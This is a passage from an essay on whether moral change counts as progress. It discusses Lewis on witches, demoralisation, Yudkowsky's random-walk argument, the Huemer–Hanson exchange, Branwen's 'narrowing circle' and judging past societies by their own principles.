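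Lewis's imaginary witches were murderers, so he had no reason to consider what happens when a society stops condemning people who have harmed nobody. Buchanan and Powell list this as one of ten types of moral progress. They call it proper demoralisation, which means ceasing to treat something as a moral matter when it never should have been one. Sauer gives many examples of past condemnation. John Locke would not tolerate atheists because he thought nobody could trust them. Kant considered masturbation such a serious vice that he thought it immoral even to name it. People once thought it scandalous to insure a life because doing so put a price on it.

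Correcting a factual belief can start this kind of change. Buchanan and Powell note that conservatives wrongly predicted that legalizing interracial marriage or homosexual acts would make society fall apart. Suppose a man condemned sex between men only because he feared such a collapse, and later stopped condemning it. On Lewis's account his principles haven't changed, because he had only derived the rule against sex between men from a principle about protecting society. That may be true of him, but most people learn such rules as children, without the reasons behind them, and may never connect them with a more general principle. If a society stops teaching its children that gay men are wicked, the morality they learn has improved, even if their parents changed their minds only about the facts.

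However, someone has to decide which cases of demoralisation are proper. Finnis could agree that no disaster followed when the law changed and still think people are wrong to approve of homosexual acts. Evidence of harmlessness can settle the matter only for people who think harmless conduct is permissible. Societies can also stop condemning things they should condemn, as Sauer says happens with atrocities in war.

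### Would a random walk look like progress?

People who call these changes progress are judging them by present values. In *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how we could tell real progress from a random walk, a path on which chance decides each step. If we judge past societies by how much their values differed from ours, they will seem to have been getting better whatever path they took. Suppose a society's attitude to flogging moves one point up or down each year on the toss of a coin. Its typical distance from the present attitude will be about the square root of the number of years, so about ten points a century ago, five points 25 years ago, and zero now. People looking back will see their ancestors approaching the right answer, wherever the walk ended.

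American opinion on the death penalty is a real example, since support rose between 1971 and 1994 and has fallen since. Supporters in 1994 could see the previous two decades as moral improvement, just as opponents now can see the three decades since then.

One possible reply is that we do not consider ourselves perfect. Yudkowsky, for instance, can imagine later generations condemning how we treat chimpanzees, but he says this does not prove that earlier changes had any direction. A reader of his post suggested counting how often societies have reversed a moral judgment, since a random walk should produce more reversals than directed change would. This test is weaker than it sounds, because a coin-toss walk crosses its starting point only three or four times in a hundred steps on average, so an attitude can easily stay on one side for a long time by chance. We would need to look at many attitudes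 in many societies.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, outlines a test on that scale. He imagines rating cultures from −1 to +1 on each of 26 values over several centuries or millennia. If cultures are slowly learning what is right, those far from the correct rating should tend to move towards it, and those already near it should tend to stay there. If values change at random, cultures should not stick at any particular rating, and trends should run in both directions. Schwitzgebel has not carried out the test and admits it would be difficult to do well. Researchers would not need to know beforehand which values are correct, but if they found that cultures tend towards certain values, they would still have to show that this happens because those values are correct.

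The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks we already have enough evidence that there are objective moral truths. In *Testing Moral Progress*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes his argument that over centuries, and in nearly every country, people have become more liberal about war, slavery, torture, execution, women's suffrage and much else. "This is not a random walk", Huemer writes. He thinks the best explanation is that people are gradually discovering these truths.

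Hanson argues that this explanation has three consequences, and he doubts that the evidence fits them. First, moral beliefs should change fastest when people are getting relevant information fastest. Second, societies that know each other's views should learn from one another, so moral learning cannot explain much of the difference between societies at any one time. Third, rational learners should not change their views steadily in one direction, because someone who can predict that she will become more liberal should become more liberal now.

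The third consequence needs a qualification, because a steady trend on one question is compatible with rational learning. Suppose a woman thinks a moral claim is as likely to be true as false, and is about to receive a piece of evidence that points the right way 80 per cent of the time. Her confidence will move to either 80 or 20 per cent, and she cannot predict which because she considers them equally likely. But if the claim is true, her confidence after the evidence will average 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20, or 68 per cent, so someone who already knew the truth would expect her to move towards it. Huemer also has to explain why people began on the illiberal side of so many different questions, which is harder.

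Hanson prefers the simpler explanation that people's values change as their societies grow richer. Rich countries are more liberal than poor ones, countries become more liberal as they grow richer, and a sudden increase in wealth brings a sudden change in values. Smyth treats a similar pattern as a sign of reliable judgment, and the pattern alone does not show who is right. Wealth might give people better information, or it might change what they care about. Researchers could try to find out which happened in the case of a particular punishment.

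Sauer believes in moral progress but not in objective moral facts. He rejects arguments like Huemer's because he thinks societies have always shared basic values, which leaves no convergence for realists to explain. As evidence of such agreement, Blunden cites research by Oliver Curry and colleagues that found widely shared norms of caring for family, reciprocity in trade, fairness in dividing resources and respect for property. This is better evidence than Lewis had that moralities differ only modestly. But two people can accept all these norms and still disagree about whether to hang a murderer.

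### The gods who dropped out

The philosopher Peter Singer describes moral progress as an expanding circle of concern that began with the family and has grown to include all humans and some animals. In *The Narrowing Circle*, Gwern Branwen argues that this story leaves out everything that modern people have stopped caring about. The Greeks and Romans thought they had obligations to gods, spirits and sacred places, and cities consulted oracles on matters of state. Today, hardly anyone asks whether a new road will offend a local god. We do not see this as a loss of moral concern, because we say the gods never existed. Branwen quotes Lewis's passage on witches to show how much moral judgments can depend on what people believe exists.

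If sparing witches we do not believe in does not make us more humane, then neglecting gods we do not believe in does not make us more callous. Anyone who excuses the neglect of the gods on the grounds of disbelief should not also cite the end of the witch trials as evidence of growing kindness, at least to the extent that disbelief ended them. The results still differ, because real people died in the witch trials, whereas if there are no gods, nobody suffered when people stopped sacrificing to them.

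Disbelief does not explain all of this narrowing. Branwen notes that most people in nearly every country are still religious, yet builders often go ahead even where some people think spirits live. Either these believers care less about the spirits than their ancestors did, or they do not believe in them as firmly as they say.

Branwen makes a similar argument about punishment. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, perhaps because treason has become less dangerous rather than because the country has become more merciful. No foreign army is likely to invade, and a modern traitor could not do the kind of damage that Benedict Arnold could have done by handing West Point to the British. Nuclear espionage was a serious threat, and the country did execute Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for it. Branwen suspects that executions would return if the United States were in real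 danger again. If so, the verdict changed because the circumstances did, which doesn't require either generation to have been wrong about the facts or to have changed its principles.

### Judging the past by its own principles

Correcting factual errors gives us a way to compare past and present without measuring the past against our own values. Paul Gowder, a reader of Yudkowsky's post, gives a hypothetical example of people who always believe that beings as intelligent as themselves, with equally complex social and emotional lives, deserve equal treatment. After five hundred years, they discover that a group they had excluded fits this description. When they begin to treat its members as equals, they improve by a standard that they held throughout.

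We can apply the same method to the witch trials. The judges wanted to punish people who had harmed others by magic and to spare those who had not. Nobody they executed had harmed anyone by magic, so a court that executed none of them would do better by the judges' own principle. A judge in 1600 could accept this comparison if he accepted the facts, but he might reject one based on human rights. The method assumes that we know more about magic than he did, but people with very different values can check that assumption, for example by seeing whether the weather gets worse when executions for witchcraft stop.

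Sauer defends judgments of progress against the charge of circularity in a similar way. He compares our ancestors to chess players. If they had woken up one day as poker players, it would be arbitrary for them to call poker the better game. But he thinks moral views change more gradually, as people find faults in their old rules and try out new ones. Modern biology likewise developed within a religious worldview that people came to find unsustainable by its own standards. Gradual changes can also be for the worse, however. Lawyers built the doctrine of exceptional crimes out of the ordinary law, and courts used it to condemn innocent people.

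This method also shows only whether people have become better at following a principle, which is no improvement if the principle is bad. Suppose an inquisitor wants to burn all heretics and nobody else. He learns to recognise them more accurately, so he stops burning orthodox Christians by mistake and finds heretics who had been hiding from him. By his own principle he is doing better. A modern reader may think he is doing much worse, especially if he now burns more people, but that judgement has to rely on a moral principle he rejects.
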